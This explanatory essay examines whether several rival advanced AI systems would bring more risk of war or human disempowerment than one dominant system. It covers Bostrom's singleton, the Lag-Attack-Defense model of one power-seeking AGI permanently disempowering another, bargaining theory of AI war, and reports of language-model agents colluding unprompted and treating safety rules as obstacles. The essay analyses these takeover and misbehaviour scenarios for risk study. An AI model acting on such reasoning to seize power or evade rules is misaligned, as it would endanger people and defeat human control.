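# Several competing advanced AI systems: the argument that they raise the risk of conflict or human disempowerment, and the objections to it

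## What is the argument about one advanced AI system or several?

Companies and governments in several countries are trying to build AI systems at least as capable as people, and more than one of them may succeed. Some researchers argue that a world with several such systems, each serving a different company, state or goal, could end in war or in an economy that people no longer control, and that a world with one dominant system would be safer. Others argue that several systems would restrain one another and that a single dominant system would be more dangerous.

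Much of the debate mixes the claim that several advanced AI systems would be dangerous with the claim that they would be more dangerous than one. A person can think a world of rival systems would be very dangerous and still prefer it to a world under a single system, so the evidence for each claim needs to be considered separately.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is one far more capable than people in nearly every field. Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, with or without violence.

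The principal of an AI system is the person, company or state whose instructions or interests the system should serve. A system is aligned with some party when its goals match that party's goals. A system aligned with its principal will help the principal ruin a competitor or win a war if the principal wants that, while a system aligned with humanity as a whole would not.

It is hard to align an AI system with anyone's goals. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe an experiment in which a program learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed coins at random, the program still dodged every obstacle on its way to the right-hand end, but ignored the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

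In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one actor with AI, can overrule all others. In a multipolar outcome, several systems or actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Some outcomes fall between the two. For example, one state's AI systems might outclass all others while a rival state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The number of copies of a system is a poor guide to where a world falls on this spectrum. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can cheaply duplicate a trained system and run millions of instances of it. If a million copies all serve one government and nobody can stop them, the world is still unipolar. Pierucci and colleagues consider the possibility, raised by researchers at Google DeepMind, that AGI will arise as a patchwork of many specialised agents (AI systems that plan and act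 with little human intervention) that pass work to one another. The network as a whole would have the general ability, but no single agent would. Whether such a network is one system or thousands depends on whether anybody can direct all of it.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. That agency may be good or bad, and could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

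Bostrom took the idea of a singleton seriously mainly because it could help with coordination. Many independent agencies may be unable to solve certain problems even when every agency would gain from a solution. In an arms race, each state might prefer that all of them stop, but none dares to stop alone, and no authority above them can enforce a general halt. A singleton could enforce one. Bostrom also acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

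Eight years later, in the early chapters of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a single system with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, could destroy humanity if its goals were wrong. In chapter 11 he considered multipolar outcomes, in which no system gets that far ahead, mostly in economic terms. Owners could copy digital workers as easily as any other software, so competition would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy, which may be far less than a human needs to live on. Bostrom compares human workers with horses after the arrival of the engine. Competition might also favour whatever kinds of mind work most cheaply, whether or not their lives contain anything that people value. A multipolar arrangement might not last, since one power could still pull ahead or the powers could unite by treaty.

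Bostrom describes disasters both with one advanced AI system and with several. The points above don't show which outcome is worse, so anyone who concludes that several systems are worse needs further argument.

### The argument step by step

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Several very capable AI systems will exist at the same time, and none will be able to overrule the rest.
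2. The goals of these systems will diverge, because their principals want different things or because the systems do not share their principals' goals.
3. Divergent goals together with competition will produce war, unsafe haste in development, or the displacement of people from the economy and from government.
4. A single system that could overrule all others would avoid these harms.
5. Therefore several systems are worse than one.

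Premises 1 to 3, if true, establish the danger, but they describe only a multipolar world, so they cannot show that a unipolar world is better. That comparison depends on premise 4 and on a further assumption that a single system would not bring harms of its own that are just as bad. Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry among several systems carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that a single system eliminates that risk but has a 30% chance of serving a tyrant or pursuing goals that no person chose. The conclusion would then be false even though rivalry is dangerous and a single system prevents it.

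Premise 4 also fits some of the harms better than others. One dominant system would rule out war between AI systems, since war needs at least two sides. Unsafe haste is different because it happens while developers are still racing, and the race can end with one system as easily as with several. A single system could also cause displacement, pushing people out of work and government as thoroughly as several competing systems could. The cause would be its own goals or those of its principal, rather than pressure to keep up with rivals.

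Premise 2 can hold even if each system is aligned with the actor it serves. Hammond and colleagues state that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors have diverging interests. For example, two systems that faithfully serve states in a border dispute would have conflicting goals. If the systems are misaligned with their principals, their goals may still diverge, in ways nobody intended. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is a real prospect for capable models, which can acquire objectives that their training did not single out and then treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Premise 2 would largely fail if every system were aligned with humanity as a whole, but humanity has no agreed set of goals, and the companies and states that pay for AI systems mostly want systems that serve them.

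Competition is also linked to the loss of human control. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop. If they are right, an organisation that requires human approval for each decision will tend to lose to one that does not, and people will gradually give up control without anyone having decided that they should.

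### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide what can go wrong more carefully than the loose description "war, haste or displacement" does. Their categories depend on whether the agents share the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but fail to act together on it. In an example from the report by Hammond and colleagues, experimenters trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both versions aimed to let an ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models are long out of date and the set-up makes failure likely by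 design, so the figures are not a forecast. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of trouble to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a result off the Pareto frontier among agents with different but overlapping objectives, which means that some other available result would have left at least one party better off and none worse off. This definition covers much more than war. For example, several fishing fleets might share a lake, each with an AI manager that gains by taking a larger catch this year. If they all do so, the stock collapses and every fleet loses. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models in GovSim, a simulation of similar problems involving a lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution, and even the most advanced models sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases.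 The definition also covers trivial cases, such as an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, leaving everyone else without one.

Collusion occurs when AI agents that people want to compete cooperate instead, in a way that harms someone outside the arrangement. For example, two shops might let AI agents set their prices, and both agents might keep prices high at the customers' expense. This can happen without anyone planning it. Pierucci and colleagues report that language-model agents in market settings have divided up goods between them or reduced competition without being told to, while each pursued the goal its designers had set. Hammond and colleagues add that it may be hard to say that simpler trading programs intend to collude at all, which makes laws written for human conspirators awkward to apply.

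Of these three kinds of failure, the argument about rival systems depends chiefly on conflict, which comes from the divergence of goals in premise 2. Miscoordination arises most naturally when one principal splits a job among many agents, so it could also be common in a unipolar world. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a Gradient Institute report on AI agents inside a single organisation, summarises the problem: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Collusion is a problem mainly for people on the other side of the debate, who hope that several systems would restrain one another.

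More capable AI systems should coordinate more smoothly when they share a goal. But Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse when the systems' goals conflict with one another or with the outcome people want. They accept that AI could help to settle conflicts by searching a wider range of compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. However, they argue that advanced systems might still fight each other, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight among themselves.

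Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy covers the dangers of having many AI systems, excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. They mention benefits of having many systems, including decentralisation, robustness and a wider spread of the gains, but leave them almost entirely aside. Their long list of hazards was therefore not designed to support a case for one dominant system.

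### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

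Multi-agent risks, which cover conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, ranked outside the top five for severity, with an average of no more than 3.44 on the five-point scale. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in these risks, so the ranking was not due to a lack of people who knew the subject. Multi-agent risks also missed the top five when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, with no more than 21.6% choosing them. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks between 5% and 10%.

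Two other entries in the study bear more directly on the dispute. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 for severity, tied for the highest, and 16.6% for the chance of a catastrophe if nothing changes. Power centralisation, meaning the concentration of power and resources in those who own powerful AI, scored 3.47 and 18.0%. With pragmatic efforts, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for power centralisation, so the experts seem to have thought the risk from racing easier to reduce.

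These estimates don't show that several systems would be better than one. The 95% intervals for the two risks overlap almost completely if nothing changes (12.0% to 21.6% for racing, 12.1% to 24.8% for centralisation), and different groups of experts rated them. The definition of power centralisation given to the experts is also about unequal benefits and concentrated ownership, and an AI system that can overrule the whole world is a much more extreme case.

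Multi-agent risks may rank modestly partly because the study counts some of their harms under other risks. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk, and a war with AI-designed weapons would presumably count under weapons. Saeri and colleagues also note that the estimates may be too high, because experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do, and people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The study's time span also limits its relevance, since the argument about several superintelligences is mainly about a permanent loss of human control, which is very different from a loss of $100 billion before late 2030.

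Some participants compared one system with many in their written comments, and they disagreed. One was more afraid of many cooperating agents working too fast for human oversight than of a sudden leap by the first AGI. Another expected a growing population of narrow agents, each optimising a limited goal such as profit or user engagement, and so put less weight on extreme outcomes. This participant thought a single superintelligence would be either aligned or catastrophic, while many lesser systems would do real economic and social damage on a smaller scale.

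## Would several systems coexist, or would one prevail?

The argument's first premise is that several very capable AI systems will exist at the same time and none will be able to overrule the rest. The premise is false if one system gets far enough ahead to disable its rivals before they can protect themselves.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the term with states in mind, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A country that could dictate terms for two years until a rival caught up would not qualify. The paper calls it deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

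*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a study guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that the leader in some past technological races was a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom thought a lead of that length could be enough for one project to prevail if AI progress accelerates, because a project that started only slightly later might be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

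The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, in a reply that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need a 100-fold jump.

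One reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He added that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

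Another reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent because a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards also had help from European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that an AI system could win allies too, for example by advising one side in a human war. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that even gradual progress could leave one actor dominant, though he describes this as at best one argument among many.

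*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a different objection, that the leader may not be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, the leader would also have to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrents, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast it could turn better AI into weapons.

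### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (Simon Goldstein) put the question in mathematical form in a draft paper. They consider two AGIs that both seek power. The first to become capable enough attacks the second, and the second tries to get a defence ready in time. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
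- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and execute an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and execute a defence.

By definition, an attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence. It fails against a rival that has.

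Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can strike at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which simplifies to AT < LT + DT. For example, suppose the follower starts 30 days late (LT), an attack takes 40 days (AT) and a defence takes 15 (DT). The leader wins with five days to spare, even though defending takes less than half as long as attacking.

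The result of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model does not depend on takeoff time, which puts them at odds with Bostrom. They quote an example of his in which AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and one project has a six-month lead. The AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point, and Bostrom concludes that it would have a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model this gap in capability makes no difference, because a completed defence holds however strong the attacker is. That is a very strong assumption about a contest with a superintelligence, and Bostrom's conclusion seems more plausible to me.

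Nobody knows the real values of these durations, so the authors show how to work with probabilities. One way is to rank the three remaining durations from longest to shortest. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the leader is certain to win. If the attack time is the longest of the three, the result depends on whether the other two add up to more than it. In the authors' example, someone expects a lag of months, attack and defence times of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack:

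| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, since the leader may also win in some of the remaining cases.

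The other way is to give each duration a normal distribution and calculate the probability that LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. If the mean lag is 60, the mean attack time 6 and the mean defence time 3, the mean of this expression is 57. The standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, which combine to about 3.3 if the durations are independent, so the leader is almost certain to win. In the paper's second case, the means are 15, 30 and 3, and the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. The expression then has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.003.

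These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts. They are very sensitive to the inputs. Raising the mean lag in the second case from 15 to 27 lifts the leader's chance from 0.3% to 50%. The assumption of independence matters too. More capable systems would probably attack and defend faster, while the lag depends largely on how far apart the developers started. Taking the units as days, if attack and defence both became ten times faster in the second case, an attack would take 3 days while the mean lag would still be 15 days, and the leader would win almost every time.

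Limiting the resources available to AI systems makes it harder for the leader to prevail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 51 behind the leader. The follower's defence is ready at 101, so the leader narrowly wins. If scarcer resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower's defence is ready at 126, before the attack is complete.

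### What the model leaves out

The simple model rests on eight assumptions, and the authors relax four of them in detail.

They first drop the assumption that the leader always attacks. A system that maximises expected utility will attack only if the chance of success justifies the risk. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It will then attack if it puts its chance of success above 50%. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −900, the threshold rises to 95%, and a leader that is 92% sure of winning would hold back. If a failed attack is no worse than doing nothing, any chance of success is enough. The follower loses everything if it is caught without a defence, so it will usually defend itself even if the defence will probably come too late.

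The result changes little if either system can attack or defend. The follower's attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, which is a much harder condition to meet, and the leader may strike first. But if neither system knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend, because each might be the follower. In that case, its attack is less likely to work and its rival may already be preparing one.

Adding more systems also makes a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92% chance against each of five rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 66%. But if the rivals ran similar software, the outcomes would be far from independent, because one flaw might be enough to disable them all. A more varied population of systems would therefore probably be harder to defeat.

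The other four assumptions are that each outcome is certain once the durations are fixed, that there is only one round, that neither system knows what the other has decided, and that the two cannot make a deal. If the first of these were relaxed, Bostrom's point about takeoff would matter again, because the chance of success could depend on how much more capable the attacker is when it strikes. Reliable deals would favour coexistence, though the paper expresses doubt that a leader would keep one.

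The model also gives both systems the same takeoff, attack and defence times. If one were slower, perhaps because its developers had spent effort on safety, takeoff time would no longer cancel out. The model leaves out human governments, some of which have nuclear weapons and might attack a leading project. The paper advises against using the model for conflicts between AI systems and humanity, which would probably look more like conventional war. I think the model is most useful for showing which quantities matter. A short lag doesn't guarantee coexistence, and the systems could still coexist after a long lag if attacks are slow enough.

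### Whether attack or defence is easier

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defending to take longer than attacking, because work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. They add that more investment may shift the advantage to defenders.

They take that point from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. Earlier writers often treated the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker had to spend $3 million to beat a defender who had spent $1 million, the balance was 3:1, which implies that $6 million would just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. An attacker can go around a wall that covers only half a border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice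 as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done notably better.

Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. A defender's software contains N unknown flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, with each side's discoveries independent of the other's. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

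min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 if each finds eight, and none if each finds all ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Under the same formula, the advantage of a two-to-one lead depends on how capable both sides are. An attacker gets 3.2 usable flaws when its capacity is 4 and the defender's is 2, 5 when the capacities are 10 and 5, and none when they are 20 and 10, because the defender has then found every flaw. A follower with good enough tools could therefore be safe from a leader with much better ones, at least from this kind of attack.

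The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although in practice someone still has to write and install a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated tools ambiguous, but they think the tools would clearly favour defence in the long run if they could find most of a system's flaws faster than new ones appear. The defender also benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

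Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, each missile that gets through has an 80% chance of striking the ship, and the two sides fire equal numbers, 10 attacking missiles produce four hits on average and 100 produce 40. More investment on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because interceptors would get in each other's way if the defender filled the sky with them.

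Whether easier attacks help a leader gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on whether the victim can still retaliate. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, attacks disarm the victim, so making them easier favours a single winner. But if nuclear missiles remain hard to stop, a weaker state whose weapons survive a first strike can still punish a stronger one, so several powers can coexist even though none can defend itself well. A leader would have to find and disable those weapons before their owner could use them, which is harder than breaking into a competitor's data centre.

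### What could widen or close a lead

The returns to self-improvement largely determine whether a small lead grows. If AI capability doubles at regular intervals for everyone, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). A three-month lead means a factor of about 1.2 if capability doubles every year and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month, so a general acceleration of AI research increases the leader's advantage even if the lag stays the same. If each improvement makes the next one harder, so that growth is slower than exponential, the factor shrinks over time. If growth is faster than exponential, the factor rises, and even a short head start could become overwhelming.

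The length of a training cycle limits how often AI can improve itself. If developers need four months to train a successor model, a three-month lead is less than one generation. AI systems might avoid this limit by improving the software around a model or by learning while in use, which can both be faster than training a new model from scratch, but chips and electricity would still take time to obtain.

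A leader must also turn capability into power before the others catch up. Sabotaging a rival's training run through a cyberattack might take days or weeks. Winning elections, cornering the market in chips or building an army would take far longer, and rivals would be improving throughout.

*Paths to singleton*, an essay that sets out the conditions for one AI system to take control, describes several forces that keep rivals close in capability. Research secrets leak. Developers may earn the most by renting out their AI, which lets competitors use it to build their own. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, followers gain more by catching up than the leader gains by pulling further ahead. A single winner becomes more likely if a developer can keep its discoveries secret and devote its AI to improving itself.

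The same essay considers why strong actors don't usually take everything from weak ones today. Conquest takes a lot of resources, and much of what the weak can offer is their skill, which is hard to seize. AI could change this, because a victorious system could run copies of itself on captured computers. Defenders might respond by making their hardware or software useless to a conqueror, or by agreeing to punish any system that attacks another. A leader that could beat any single rival might still lose to several acting together.

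Economic growth is another possible route to dominance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Many people took this as evidence that AI developers would converge in capability. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that equally capable models need not lead to equal economic outcomes. A country with far more computing power, for instance, could run many more copies of a similar model. The paper also examines whether an early lead could compound.

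### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a list of models that set a record on its index of AI capabilities. Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.1. OpenAI took it back 23 days later and then beat its own record three times. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, 0.8 points more than OpenAI's best model from April. The record had risen by 9.4 points in the 203 days since Google DeepMind's score. At that rate, Anthropic's lead equals a little over two weeks of progress, and it is well within the margin of error.

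Anthropic's lead was negligible on that measure but substantial on another from the same month. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model on its own index, which uses a different scale. In the most heavily weighted part of that index, AI judges compare the work of AI agents, with human performance set at 1,000. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,818 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,531. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Claude Fable 5 would win about 84% of comparisons between the two.

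More recent figures compare proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days later open-weight models reached the same scores as proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. The gap seems to be somewhat longer for hacking and other cyber skills, which matter most for a fast attack on a rival. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best proprietary models from six to seven months earlier.

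These delays are a rough guide to lag time in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. With a lag of 93 days, the leader wins if it can disable its rival within 93 days plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. With a lag of two weeks, the leader would have to act much faster. Lags this short support the first premise if taking over or disabling a rival would take many months, but support it much less if a superintelligence could do it in a few days.

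All these figures describe models that developers have released. Artificial Analysis called Claude Fable 5 "the first public Mythos-class model", which suggests that models of that class existed before the public could use one. The gap between developers' unreleased models may be smaller or larger than the gap between their released ones. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could be well ahead without any ranking showing it, and a single winner is most likely in that situation.

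## Why would capable AI systems fight when a deal would cost them less?

If no AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, several powerful systems will coexist. The argument's third premise is that their divergent goals could then lead to war. This premise needs support because rivals with opposed goals often settle. Companies in a patent dispute, for example, usually reach an agreement before trial because a trial would cost them both money. War is far more destructive than a trial, so very capable systems would have an even stronger reason to find a deal.

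The political scientist James Fearon asked this question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful settlement would have left both better off. Fearon argued that to explain a war between rational states, we have to show what kept them from such a settlement. It isn't enough to point out that no higher authority stops states from fighting, or that each expects to gain from victory.

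### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100, such as control of a large group of data centres. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 whether it wins or not. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 50. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it will let A have up to 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split in the bargaining range, where A gets between 50 and 70, to a war.

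If the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and war would inflict losses of c_A and c_B on the two sides, then both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total losses from war, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides prefer to it.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. First, each side has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the prize over a 50% chance of all of it. Third, the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, or make up the difference with payments.

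The weaker side can still get a bad deal when a bargaining range exists. If A had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, it would demand at least 98 out of 100, leaving B with at most 2. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI and people. It limits the analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power for this reason, since far more powerful systems might not bargain with people at all.

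### Hidden strength and bluffing

Now suppose that A and B each believe they have a 75% chance of winning. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war and demands at least that much. B also expects 65, so it offers A at most 35, and no deal satisfies both. Some optimism doesn't prevent a deal. With these costs, a deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120%, but here they add up to 150%.

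Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so a large disagreement requires that at least one side knows something the other doesn't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of the gap to Japan's better intelligence about Russian forces and better knowledge of its own army.

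War can also break out when the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose A still has a 60% chance of winning, but doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 30. A could demand 70, which B would accept in either case, or 90, which B would accept only if its losses would be 30. If A thinks there is a 60% chance of the larger losses, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, where 50 is A's expected payoff from war. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

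B can't solve this by telling A how much it would lose in a war, because A has no reason to believe the answer. Whatever its real losses would be, B does best by giving the answer that leads A to demand the least. German leaders dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914 partly because they expected Russia to bluster. A costly signal, such as mobilising an army, is more convincing because a bluffer might not be willing to send it, but mobilising can also bring war closer.

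Honestly disclosing a strength can also destroy it. Japan could not have explained its war plan to Russia without making the plan less likely to work. This problem would be especially severe for AI systems that fight with cyberattacks, because a system that proved its strength by listing the flaws it had found in its rival's software would show the rival what to fix.

Goldstein expects AI systems and people to be especially likely to disagree about their relative strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Two AI systems with similar training might analyse evidence similarly, which would remove the third difficulty, but each would still have secrets and gain by bluffing.

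Hidden information is a less convincing explanation for long wars. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually know a lot about each other. Powell also points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, whereas in the simple model of hidden information, better knowledge should have produced a deal.

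### Promises that a stronger party would break

Rational parties can fight even if they know everything about each other, because one of them may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Suppose that 10 of the prize of 100 becomes available now and the other 90 later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but everyone knows that its chance will soon fall to 20%. Each side still loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes whatever part of the prize neither side has received yet.

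If A fights now, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50. If A waits, B can give it at most the 10 available now. Later, B could expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war over the remaining 90, so B will never let A have more than 28 of it. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 + 28 = 38 to A, which is less than the 50 it expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

A deal that gave A 10 now and 45 later would be better for both sides than a war today. A would get 55 instead of 50, and B would get 45 instead of an expected 30. But once B is stronger, it can expect 62 from fighting and only 45 from keeping the deal, and A can foresee this. Fearon stresses that a declining side in this position fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and that it need not expect an attack.

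The example assumes that neither side minds risk or discounts the future, that a war settles the matter for good, and that nobody can enforce a deal. It also assumes that B can't slow its own rise or hand over other assets in advance. A peaceful deal would be possible if 30 of the 100 were available at once instead of 10, because A could then get up to 30 + 24 = 54 by waiting. It would also be possible if A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, because A could then get up to 10 + 46 = 56. The war results from a large shift in power that comes before much of the prize can change hands. Powell finds this mechanism behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

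Fearon also gives a version with an endless series of periods, in which full control of the prize is worth 1 per period. If the rising side's chance of winning jumps from p₁ to p₂ after the first period, the declining side attacks at once when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period relative to the current one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero. An extremely patient party would therefore go to war to prevent almost any lasting decline, because it would bear the cost of war once but the decline for ever. An AI system that cared about the distant future nearly as much as the present would be this patient.

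Large, fast shifts in power seem more likely between AI systems than between states. Armies and economies usually take years to grow, while a system might improve sharply after a single training run. Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in capability and self-improvement would make it hard for AI and people to strike credible bargains, and both reasons also apply to bargains between AI systems. A system that expects a rival to pull far ahead has a motive to attack while it still can. States could have the same motive, and *Demonstrating Restraint* models how a leading state might try to reassure a rival that fears its future power.

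An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem, even if power isn't shifting. Suppose whichever system attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. Each can then expect 65 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 65 to stay peaceful. Together they need 130, but the prize is only 100. Both would do better to share it, but neither can trust the other not to strike. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a system that has been destroyed can't punish its attacker.

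Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every deal between states. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The advantage could be larger between AI systems. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model, it is as large as possible, because an attack on a rival that hasn't finished its defence always succeeds.

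When a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to a deal is also that one side might break its promise. A and B could hold a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize, and both would prefer this to war. But if B lost, it would have nothing, and a war would still be worth 30 to it. The two sides can settle peacefully only if the loser can bind itself to accept the result.

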